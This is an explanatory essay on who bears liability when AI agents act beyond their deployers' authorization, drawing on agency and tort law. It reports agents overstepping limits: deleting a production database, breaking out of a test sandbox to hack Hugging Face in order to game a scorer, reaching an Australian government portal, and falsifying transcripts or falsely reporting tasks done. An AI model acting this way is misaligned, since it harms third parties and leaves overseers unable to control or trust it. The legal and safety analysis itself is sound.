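# Who pays when an AI agent acts outside its deployer's authorization

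## The question, the parties and the legal terms

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans a task and carries it out with tools that let it search the web, edit files, send messages and spend money. Businesses and individuals set limits on what their agents may do, but sometimes an agent exceeds those limits and somebody loses money. The loss could fall on whoever gave the agent its task, the firm that built it, the service through which it acted, or the person it harmed. Lawyers have little case law to go on because very few such disputes have reached the courts, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary of a July 2026 statement on AI harms under English law.

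In a hypothetical case, a furniture maker that needs steel brackets tells its AI purchasing agent to collect quotes of up to $5,000 and to buy nothing. The agent's account on a trade marketplace can request quotes but cannot place orders. While searching a shared folder for old invoices, the agent finds the finance director's login to the same marketplace. It uses that login to sign a $50,000 order, and the supplier starts cutting steel the next morning.

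Which company suffers the loss depends on the legal rule that determines whether the order binds the furniture maker. If the order is binding, the furniture maker has paid $50,000 for brackets it did not want. If it is not, the supplier has custom steel brackets and no buyer.

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) in May 2026, reports the discussions of a working group of more than 20 lawyers from government, universities and industry. It lists seven kinds of actor. Model developers supply the language model, tooling providers supply the connectors that let the model use a browser or a database, platform providers offer services for building agents, and system providers assemble the finished product. Deployers are businesses that use the agent, end users are individuals who use it, and third parties are the people its actions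 affect.

Four roles are enough for most purposes. The developer trains the model or builds the agent product. Often one firm does each, and their defences differ, so it sometimes matters which one a claimant is suing. The deployer is the business or person that sets the agent to work and gives it its task, credentials and limits. A platform is a service through which the agent acts, such as a marketplace, a cloud host or a payment network. IMDA's "platform providers" belong with the developers instead. The victim is whoever suffers the loss first, which can be the deployer.

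One company can hold two of these roles. In a hypothetical that IMDA's group worked through, a user named Alice tells her AI agent to book a popular class that opens at midnight. The cloud host that stores her details is down for maintenance, Alice is asleep, and the agent hacks the host to get them, which makes the host both a platform and a victim.

### Three meanings of "authorized"

People who argue about the bracket order may be using "authorized" in three senses. The furniture maker's lawyer says the order was unauthorized because the firm never permitted it. An engineer may call it authorized because the login was valid and the marketplace's software accepted the order. The marketplace's lawyer cares whether the marketplace, which owns the system, allowed that use of it.

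Computer scientists distinguish sharply between permission and ability. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that the availability of a tool shows only what an agent can invoke, not what it is authorized to do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses set notation to make the same point. *K* is the set of actions an agent can technically produce, given its model, tools, credentials and surroundings, and *A* is the ceiling of authority that its principal has declared. An action does not belong to *A* merely because it belongs to *K*. The paper gives the example of a research agent that can construct a valid request to a broker although its permissions forbid it to place an order.

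The problem is actions that are in *K* but outside *A*. When the purchasing agent found the director's login, *K* gained one very expensive action, but *A* did not change. Containment (narrow credentials, sealed-off working environments, spending caps, approval steps, monitoring, shutdown) mostly works by shrinking *K* or by catching an action before it takes effect. A sentence in the agent's instructions does neither. It may influence what the agent does, but, as *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* notes, it does not by itself create an enforceable boundary.

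Zhou and Zhang stress that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. An agent allowed to read a document may still have no authority to send it to anyone. Permission can also lapse while a message that depends on it waits in a queue.

This makes a valid credential weak evidence of what the deployer wanted. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that agents act through registered legal entities, which it calls "A-corps", each with a human principal behind it. Outsiders would check a cryptographic signature to confirm that an action was authorized, and investigators could trace an access token back to the people responsible. That trail would be useful, but in the bracket case it would lead to the finance director, who did not approve the action.

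The system owner's permission is a separate matter, and it was the central issue in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that shops on Amazon for its users. In March 2026 a federal judge in California found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explained that, on this view, a user's consent may not be enough where a website prohibits AI agents.

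Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm, reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the ruling in August. The judges reasoned that the agent is "a tool, not a person" under the federal anti-hacking statute, and that the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers. In September the court left that decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The reversal depended on who had accessed the servers. The user's permission is still separate from the site owner's, so an agent can have one without the other.

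Small changes to the bracket story produce most of the combinations:

| What the agent does | Did the deployer permit it? | Could the software do it? | Did the system's owner allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests quotes through its own marketplace account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Requests quotes from a supplier whose website bans AI agents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Signs the $50,000 order with the director's login | No | Yes | Doubtful: the account may buy, but the marketplace issued it to the director |
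| Tries to place the same order from its quote-only account | No | No | No |

Who pays depends first on what the deployer permitted. An act is unauthorized if it falls outside that permission, even if the software could perform it. The system owner's permission also matters when the owner sues.

### Four ways an agent leaves its limits

The same $50,000 order could come about in four ways, and they point towards different defendants.

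The agent may use a forbidden means to reach the goal it was given. Suppose the best quote expires at midnight and the agent signs to hold the price. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes safeguards for the company's coding agent, calls this "overeager" behavior and gives the example of an agent that uses a credential it found. Alice's midnight booking is overeager in this sense. Such behavior is hard to spot in advance because the agent's goal is exactly what the user asked for.

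Or the agent may misread a vague instruction. If the purchasing manager typed "get the brackets sorted, 5,000 max", an agent could take 5,000 as the number of brackets and, at $10 each, spend $50,000. Some vagueness is unavoidable. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, observe that it is impractical to anticipate every scenario when writing a task down, and *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) adds that users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer the task's scope from context. It is arguable whether the purchase was unauthorized at all, since a deployer who wrote "5,000 max" is partly responsible for the confusion.

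The line between overeagerness and honest mistakes is blurry in practice. Anthropic classes an action as an honest mistake when the agent misjudges what it will affect, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy. But it classes an agent's deletion of remote code branches as overeagerness, even though the agent had misinterpreted an instruction.

An outsider may also manipulate the agent by planting text in a web page or file that the agent reads as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. If the agent places the order as a result, the obvious course is to sue the person who planted the text, if anyone can find them. If the supplier planted it on its own quote page, its claim for the price looks very weak.

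Last, the agent may pursue a goal of its own. Perhaps its training rewarded completed purchases, and it now places orders to increase that number whether or not the firm needs brackets. Anthropic wrote, no later than March 2026, that it did not see this in practice, though it tests for it in every model it releases. A deployer could do little about such a fault except contain it, so this version most directly suggests that the developer is responsible.

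The marketplace's records might look identical in all four cases. Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, and in Alice's case that reasoning showed that the agent knew it should have asked her first. But IMDA's group warned that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe what produced the action. The parties can therefore expect to dispute which kind of failure occurred, because the answer affects who pays.

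### The legal terms

*Negligence* is liability for careless harm. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, another summary of the English statement, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard that duty required, and so caused a loss that was sufficiently foreseeable. The supplier might argue that the furniture maker was careless to leave a director's login in a shared folder.

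Under *strict liability*, the claimant need not prove carelessness but may have to prove other things. The most familiar example is *product liability*, which makes suppliers liable for harm caused by their defective products. Gabison and Xian explain that in the United States the defect may be in the design, the manufacture or the warnings, and the injured person can sue anyone in the supply chain. English product liability is narrower. According to A&O Shearman, it generally requires a physical product and covers death, personal injury and damage to private property. The bracket order involves none of these harms.

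That order caused *pure economic loss*, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. Most losses caused by an agent that buys, trades or makes payments will be of this kind. Common-law courts have long been warier of negligence claims for pure economic loss than of claims for bodily injury.

*Vicarious liability* makes one person answer for another's wrong because of the relationship between them, even if the first person was not at fault. The standard case is an employer's liability for an employee. The English statement concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a legal person, although an employer can be liable for an employee who misuses one. Gabison and Xian, writing mainly about American law, are more open to extending the idea as agents become more autonomous.

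More than one party may be liable for the same loss. Under *joint and several liability*, each owes the victim the whole sum. If a court held the furniture maker and the developer jointly and severally liable for $50,000, the supplier could collect all of it from whichever had the money, and the one that paid could seek a contribution from the other. IMDA's group discussed a variant in which the law requires one actor, chosen for its finances or its closeness to the harm, to pay first and recover from the others later.

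An *indemnity* is a promise by one party to cover another's liability. The firm that sold the purchasing agent might have promised to reimburse the furniture maker for claims like this one, or the terms of sale might put the whole risk on the furniture maker. The supplier is not a party to the contract between them, so it ordinarily can't enforce that contract or lose its own claim because of it.

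### Why the agent cannot pay

A human agent, in the legal sense of a person who acts for another, may have to pay for spending beyond their authority. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) give the example of someone authorized to spend $100 on an overnight delivery who spends $150. If the extra $50 is outside their authority, the agent owes it. Human agents know they can be liable in this way, and that restrains them.

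SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports that an AI system can neither owe duties nor incur liability under English law, and IMDA's group likewise agreed that AI agents are not legal persons. Software also owns nothing, so if a court ordered the purchasing agent to pay $50,000, the money would have to come from people or firms. The A-corp proposal would create a company that could be sued, but that company could pay only what somebody had put into it or insured it for.

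### What a liability rule is for

IMDA's group agreed on four considerations. Victims should receive *compensation*. The prospect of paying should provide *deterrence* by encouraging safer conduct. Liability should be *fair*, which the group discussed in terms of accountability, with liability traditionally falling on those who took on an obligation or were at fault. The rule should also leave *room for useful activity*, since heavy liability can keep good products off the market. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, instead uses a single measure, the greatest benefit to the economy and society, and finds that existing tort law (the law of civil wrongs) needs only targeted changes to meet it.

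In the first version of the bracket case, the aims mostly support the same outcome. The furniture maker left a powerful login unsecured. Making the company pay would compensate the supplier, strike most people as fair, and encourage other firms to secure their credentials, at little cost to anyone.

Suppose the agent placed the order even though the furniture maker kept the login in a secure vault, the developer had tested the agent thoroughly, and the marketplace followed standard security practice. The supplier is just as badly off, but nobody was careless. Liability can deter such orders only if somebody could have prevented them with reasonable effort. Some members of IMDA's group feared that open-ended liability for such events would keep firms from deploying agents at all. Others replied that anyone who develops or deploys a system they know to be unpredictable has accepted the risk.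 The group did not settle the question and listed it for further study.

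## What AI agents have done without permission, and who paid

The bracket order is hypothetical, but AI agents have caused real losses in similar ways. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. According to AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a test copy of a system kept separate from the live one. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it didn't ask for help and instead deleted a storage volume that held the company's live data at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host.

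The agent deleted PocketOS's production data in nine seconds. The backups were on the same volume and were lost too, and the outage lasted about 30 hours. Jer Crane, the company's founder, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that some of his customers could not operate without the software. The loss therefore fell first on PocketOS, which had deployed the agent, and then on rental firms that had no part in running it.

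Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway's interface let one command wipe a volume and its backups without confirmation, and its access tokens carried broad permissions. PocketOS rebuilt what it could by hand. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) adds that Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion, though PocketOS still faced weeks of reconstruction. Railway's help is the only recorded assistance from the three suppliers involved (Cursor, Anthropic and Railway), though a private refund or settlement is possible.

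*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* story about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and promised to buy a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay. The organizers threatened to bar him from the event, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

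That money paid for Heyneman's attendance, not for part of the sponsorship. Since he had wanted to be at Davos anyway, it's debatable how much of it was a loss. The organizers could turn him away, which gave them some leverage that the bracket supplier lacks. They also seem to have had less at stake, since nothing in Yao's account suggests that they spent money relying on the agent's promise, whereas the supplier had started cutting steel.

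Yao also describes a harm with no clear dollar value. In February 2026 a software maintainer, someone who decides which contributions a shared project accepts, reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after the project rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly given it wide freedom to find bugs, submit fixes, respond to other developers and blog, and did not review the post. Because the operator had allowed blogging with few limits, it is hard to say whether the attack was unauthorized. The maintainer bore the harm to his reputation, and Yao mentions no payment to him.

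### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In the most serious incident on record, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, during an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The fullest accounts are a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

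The evaluation, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in an environment that it intended to isolate from the internet, and switched off some safeguards so the scores would reflect the models' full ability. The agents had permission to attack only the targets inside the test. They escaped the test environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 servers, gained administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure, and took credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories.

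Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible to solve. METR found that these agents looked for ways to trick the automated scorer and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. METR's understanding is that OpenAI never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face.

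This is the "overeager" pattern on a large scale, with hundreds of agents using means that OpenAI had not allowed to pursue a goal it had set. The number of agents was given as about 700 in a legal complaint and about 1,200 at a Senate hearing. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, roughly 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

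OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff told them they did not need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline, and it resumed its cyber evaluations two days later. In its report, OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

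Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI did not know either, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. That day, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own models were probably involved.

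Hugging Face, the victim, did much of the early work on the breach. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that safety restrictions kept the company from using commercial models from OpenAI or Anthropic to analyze the attack, so it had to use another model. Hugging Face's chief executive later praised OpenAI's collaboration, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI also had costs, since it rebuilt some of its infrastructure and stopped all work on the research model that drove the attack, but none of that spending compensated Hugging Face.

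Along the way, the agents also used an outside user's account at a storage service that OpenAI does not name, and a container (a packaged software environment) that a customer was running at the cloud company Modal. OpenAI found no evidence of wider damage at the storage service, and Modal said that nobody had compromised its platform. After small intrusions like these, the account holder may have a legal claim but hardly any loss to claim for.

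Both accounts of the incident rest on OpenAI's records. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis. OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine and had the right to remove non-public information. METR did not check OpenAI's separate report. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, typically by making it look as though they had run a different command. In a lawsuit, the transcripts would be central evidence of what the agents did.

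### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an experimental internal OpenAI model was researching how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. It had trouble finding the figures. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

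The breach happened on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing its agents' past activity. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message on 11 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

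The first notice to Services Australia was also incomplete. According to that email, OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that by the end of September, OpenAI was publicly saying the model had retrieved some. An agency that relied on the email might have left those credentials unchanged for more than two weeks.

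OpenAI's agents had also reached systems at three other Australian agencies. OpenAI notified the Victorian health department on 10 September, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September and the national health institute on 24 September. It said the activity at the institute had not met its threshold for disclosure because the agents appeared to have retrieved public statistics, although they had also tried and failed to bypass access controls there. OpenAI did not otherwise say in its public account what its thresholds were.

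The severity of the Medicare breach is disputed. Bot Mutiny summarizes an analysis by the security news site The Record, which examined archived copies of the portal and found that it had given guests access to its statistics since 2025. Some of the files the agent supposedly planted may have been charts the portal generated for every visitor. OpenAI later said that the model had run commands and retrieved credentials, and the earlier analysis does not address either claim. OpenAI also says its agents accessed no individual records at any of the four agencies, but nobody has independently confirmed this.

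The known costs to Australia are in public servants' time. Services Australia's security staff investigated and repaired the portal, the government set up a taskforce, and agencies were ordered to take stock of their older systems. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the access and for the handling of the response. It also offered the affected agencies technical support and credits from a $1 billion fund. OpenAI had faced no sanction by 24 September. According to Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026), the government has since announced plans for an AI safety regulator and a duty to report hacks.

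### Who bore the losses

| Incident | Were the developer and deployer the same firm? | How the victim found out | What the victim is known to have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | No | Its service went down | Help restoring data |
| Davos sponsorship | No | The user found the deal the next morning | Nothing for the user |
| Attack on the maintainer | No | The post was public | Nothing |
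| Hugging Face | Yes | It detected the intrusion, then learned the source a week after the attack ended | Help with the investigation |
| Medicare portal | Yes | An email 84 days later | An apology and an offer of support and credits |

No developer, deployer or platform is known to have paid a victim cash compensation in any of these cases. Victims mostly bore their own losses, and the help they did get came as labor or services. This is weak evidence about what the law requires, because all five incidents happened in 2026 and courts take much longer than a few months to decide who owes what. A lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach has already been filed.

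PocketOS could add up its lost business, but some of the other victims mainly suffered harms that are much harder to value, such as a damaged reputation or a copied code repository. If liability covers only provable financial loss, a firm might owe very little when its agents break into several networks and copy files, yet it could owe far more when an agent mistakenly buys $50,000 of brackets.

OpenAI was both developer and deployer in the two break-ins, since it trained the models, set the tasks and ran the agents. Stan (2026) reports in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that Anthropic's models also breached other organizations during testing. If Anthropic ran those tests itself, it was also both developer and deployer. In such cases, it makes no practical difference whether the developer or the deployer is liable, but they do test whether an outsider can recover anything.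 The PocketOS deletion is a better test of how to divide a loss among several firms, because different parties supplied the model, the coding product, the credentials and the backup system.

In at least three of the five incidents, an agent used forbidden means to finish an assigned task. The Davos deal may be another such case, or it may have come from a vague instruction. None of the published accounts attributes an incident to text planted by an outsider (prompt injection). That may be partly because a company hit by prompt injection is likely to report it as an ordinary cyberattack.

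Late notice matters because victims cannot claim against a firm they have not identified. Hugging Face knew about its breach within days but did not know whom to claim against until OpenAI came forward. Services Australia did not know it had anything to investigate. In both cases, the firm that might have to pay also held the records showing it was responsible. A liability rule would do little for such victims unless it also required the firm to notify them.

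Deployers can also be slow to notice problems. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study of agents with email accounts and control of their own computers, describes several agents that reported finishing tasks they had not finished. One disabled its email program to protect a secret, without reliably confirming that the sensitive message was gone. An owner who trusted such a report would learn of the problem only when something else went wrong.

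### What the incidents cannot show about frequency

These cases are public because someone chose to disclose them. Crane wrote about PocketOS on social media, the maintainer wrote about his experience, and OpenAI disclosed the Medicare access after its internal review. A company that loses a day's work to an agent has little reason to announce it, so minor losses are probably much more common than public reports of them.

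The same selection distorts the record of who paid. If a software supplier refunds an unhappy customer, the customer has less reason to complain in public, and a settlement may require silence. So cases where somebody repaid the loss could be missing from the list more often than cases where nobody did.

OpenAI's disclosures also depend on how the company classifies its agents' actions. After its agents edited a public wiki, OpenAI classified the episode as a research matter rather than a security one, SiliconANGLE reports, because it saw the edits as another example of misbehavior it had already documented. It handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and announced it the day after tracing it to its own agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls that breach the most severe activity of its kind the company has identified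 so far. That comparison covers only the activity OpenAI has found, and the company went back through earlier runs only after the July breach.

An incident rate calculated from that review, which covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs according to Information Age, would be tiny and nearly meaningless. Most runs probably gave an agent little opportunity to harm an outsider, the review may have missed some harm, and one incident can involve hundreds of agents. The runs also differ from ordinary commercial use. OpenAI's test agents at Hugging Face lacked the safeguards on its public products, which should make the tests more dangerous, but customers give their agents live credentials and real money.

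In a laboratory study, Shapira and colleagues invited twenty researchers to interact with six agents for two weeks and encouraged them to try to break the systems. The eleven resulting case studies include destructive commands and agents obeying people who were not their owners. These cases prove that such failures can happen, but because the researchers were trying to cause them, their number is almost no evidence of how often an ordinary deployer will encounter them. When left alone, the agents rarely took the initiative and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when the owners had told them to act on their own.

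## The case for charging the deployer: the law of principals and agents

The victims of the 2026 incidents mostly bore their own losses. Lawyers who want to make the deployer pay for such losses can draw on agency law, the rules on when one person (the principal) is liable for what another (the agent) does on their behalf. They argue that a business should pay when its agent oversteps its limits, because the business chose to act through the agent, set those limits and gains from its work.

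Much of the argument is about what outsiders can know. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, retells a *Forbes* report about the investor Jason Yeh, who asked an AI assistant to find open dinner reservations. The assistant booked a table instead, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee he hadn't approved. The restaurant presumably saw an ordinary booking and had no way to know that Yeh wanted only a list. The bracket supplier likewise could see an order from the finance director's account, but not the instruction to buy nothing.

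If private instructions were always a defence, principals could keep the profitable deals their agents made and disown the bad ones, as Desai and Riedl (2026) point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. Suppose the price of steel rose by 30% the day after the bracket order. The furniture maker might keep its bargain and never mention the instruction. If the price fell instead, it would produce the instruction and cancel. Suppliers would soon refuse to deal with agents on those terms, and agents would then be of little use to anyone.

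Authority can also be hard to prove. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, notes that some principals authorize a deal, regret it and then deny having authorized it, and that the outsider often can't prove otherwise. An AI agent makes this worse in one respect, because the deployer usually holds the prompts and logs that would show whether it authorized the deal.

### What the principal said and what the outsider saw

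The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is the standard summary of American agency law. Courts rely on it heavily, although it is not a statute.

An agent has *actual authority* when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act as it does. This authority can go well beyond the literal instructions. In an example from Desai and Riedl, a boss tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone. The assistant chooses FedEx at $150 over UPS at $100 or the postal service at $75. That choice was probably within the assistant's implied authority, since the boss stressed the urgency and said nothing about price. A principal who leaves a lot to an agent's discretion must accept the agent's reasonable choices, even those the principal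 regrets.

The bracket order fails this test. No human assistant told to buy nothing could reasonably believe that the furniture maker wanted to spend $50,000. The vaguer instruction, "get the brackets sorted, 5,000 max", is closer to the courier example, though a sensible assistant would have asked whether 5,000 meant dollars or brackets. The furniture maker's past conduct also matters. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, a law firm, suggests that a user who repeatedly lets an AI agent perform a type of task without intervening may have given it implied authority to perform such tasks. If the agent had already bought screws four times and nobody had objected, the furniture maker would have trouble relying on its ban on purchases.

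Under *apparent authority*, the principal must honour a deal if the outsider reasonably believed that the agent had authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. This holds even if the principal had secretly limited the agent's authority. DeMott's example is *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison* (1917), in which a record company staged recitals so that audiences could compare live singers with its recordings. The company told its representative to promise singers payment only out of each recital's revenue, but he hired them on the usual unconditional terms. The company had to pay because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit.

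But the outsider's belief has to be reasonable. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a railroad company let a man take away scrap railcars, invoiced at $115,757.36, after he emailed from a Recovery Express address. His check bounced. He held no position at Recovery Express, which had given him the address because its officers had an interest in Interstate Demolition, a company linked to him. The court ruled that Recovery Express did not owe the money. It reasoned that if an email address were enough to show authority, even the night watchman could sign the contracts that the president signs.

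The finance director's login is much better evidence than an email address, since the account exists partly to place orders. But the supplier thought it was dealing with the director, who did have authority, and it had no belief about the AI agent. A court might therefore compare the order to a forged signature, which ordinarily does not bind the person whose name is on it.

The supplier would then have a better claim under a related rule, *estoppel*. A company that carelessly leads an outsider to believe a deal is being made on its behalf can be liable if the outsider justifiably acts on that belief and suffers a loss as a result. Leaving the director's password in a shared folder looks careless, and the supplier cut steel because of the order. The rule also covers a company that learns of the mistake and does not take reasonable steps to correct it. If someone at the furniture maker read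 the order confirmation at 6 p.m. and said nothing before the saws started the next morning, the supplier's case would be strong even if the password had been well guarded.

*Ratification* is approval after the event. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz explains that a court may treat an unauthorized act as authorized if the principal knowingly accepts its benefits. If the furniture maker discovers what happened, takes delivery anyway and builds chairs with the brackets, it has to pay for the brackets. It can't ratify only part of the order. A warehouse clerk who signs for the crates without knowing how the order came about probably hasn't ratified anything.

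### Employees who break the rules

The rules on authority mainly determine who is a party to a contract. For harms such as deleting a customer's files or breaking into a cloud host, the closest rule is vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for torts that employees commit within the *scope of employment*. Under the Restatement, that scope covers assigned work and conduct subject to the employer's control. It excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any of the employer's purposes.

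An act can fall within the scope of employment even if the employer has forbidden it. The classic English case is *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862). A bus company had given its drivers printed instructions not to race or obstruct other buses, but one of them pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and damaged it. The company was liable because the driver was doing his job of driving a bus and competing for passengers, even though he did it in a way the company had banned. One of the judges, Willes, said that a master could not escape liability "by giving secret instructions to his servant". Otherwise, any employer could avoid paying for accidents by telling its employees not to cause them.

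A line in an AI agent's instructions such as "never delete customer data" is much like the bus company's card. Overeager agents resemble the driver because they use forbidden means to do an assigned job. A human technician who wiped PocketOS's database while trying to fix a credential problem would almost certainly have been acting within the scope of employment.

Employers escape liability for some of their employees' acts. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), the judge distinguished a servant who goes out of his way while on his master's business from one who is on "a frolic of his own". A delivery driver who goes three streets off the route to buy lunch is on what lawyers call a *detour*, so the employer pays for a collision. A driver who takes the van to the coast for the weekend is on a *frolic*, and the employer generally does not pay. The difference is one of degree, and judges disagree about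 how much the employee's motive should count.

*Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States*, a 1968 federal appeals decision, is about as generous to victims as the American cases get. A drunken Coast Guard sailor, returning at night to his ship in a Brooklyn drydock, turned some wheels on the drydock wall, which let water into the dock's tanks. The ship slid off its blocks and part of the drydock sank. The court accepted that the sailor was serving no purpose of the Coast Guard, but still held the government liable. Judge Friendly wrote that an enterprise cannot justly disclaim accidents that are characteristic of its activities, and sailors coming back drunk from shore leave are characteristic of running a ship. He added that the government would not have been liable if the man had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking.

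The UK Supreme Court took a narrower view in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020). Morrisons, a supermarket chain, gave an internal auditor payroll data to pass to its outside auditors. The employee, who had a grudge over a disciplinary matter, secretly copied the data and published the details of almost 100,000 employees online. More than 9,000 of them sued. Morrisons had chosen him for the task, but the court held that the company was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta against it.

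The two cases would lead to the same result for most AI failures, since an overeager agent is still trying to do what its deployer asked. The results would differ when an agent pursues a goal of its own. A court following *Morrisons* would have to decide what the agent was trying to achieve, perhaps from written reasoning that may not describe what produced the act. A court following *Bushey* would ask whether breaking limits is a characteristic risk of running AI agents, which a deployer would struggle to deny after the events of 2026. *Bushey* is therefore much better support for charging deployers, although the Restatement's emphasis on the employee's purpose is closer to *Morrisons*. Yao uses the idea of a frolic to argue for charging the developer instead.

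### Where the analogy breaks

A human agent who exceeds their authority is personally liable to both the outsider they dealt with and their principal. Anyone who signs a contract for a principal implicitly promises the outsider that they have authority to do so, and owes damages if they don't. They also owe the principal a duty to stay within their authority and follow lawful instructions. Desai and Riedl add that a disobedient agent can lose reimbursement and accrued pay, and may face punitive damages for disloyalty. If a human assistant had placed the bracket order, whichever company ended up with the loss could at least have sued the assistant. A deployer that pays for its software's mistake can't sue the software, and can recover the loss from another firm, such as the developer, only if the law or a contract allows it.

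This may make little financial difference. Few assistants have $50,000 to spare, and employers rarely sue their staff. When the House of Lords allowed an employer's insurer to recover from a careless lorry driver in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the decision was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to bring such claims without evidence of collusion or wilful misconduct.

The loss of deterrence is more serious because, as Desai and Riedl observe, software isn't aware of penalties in the way people are. Kolt (2026) argues more broadly that the usual remedies for unreliable agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) might not work on AI agents, which make decisions at great speed and scale and in ways people can't interpret. This makes the deployer's job harder, but it also makes the deployer's own incentives more important, since the threat of liability can still influence the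 deployer.

Under Roman law, slaves were not legal persons and could not be sued. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes how their masters answered for their dealings. A master who had ordered the transaction was liable in full. If the slave was managing a fund the master had set aside (the *peculium*), creditors could recover only up to the fund's value. A modern version might limit the furniture maker's liability to a $5,000 account set up for its purchasing agent. Deployers would know their maximum loss, but every supplier would have to check the account's size before accepting an order. The rule would also need an exception for an agent that used somebody else's login.

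A more basic obstacle is that, under the Restatement, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent because it is not a person. DeMott, who led the drafting, compares a program to a typewriter or a fax machine. She writes that even an unexpected malfunction leaves its user in the same position as the user of any other faulty instrument, and is not like an employee's frolic. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, notes that the Restatement's comment on computer programs is qualified by "at present", and thinks the law should now recognize autonomous systems as persons for this purpose. An article in Communications of the ACM also favours treating sophisticated programs as legal agents, because this would protect both their users and the outsiders who deal with them.

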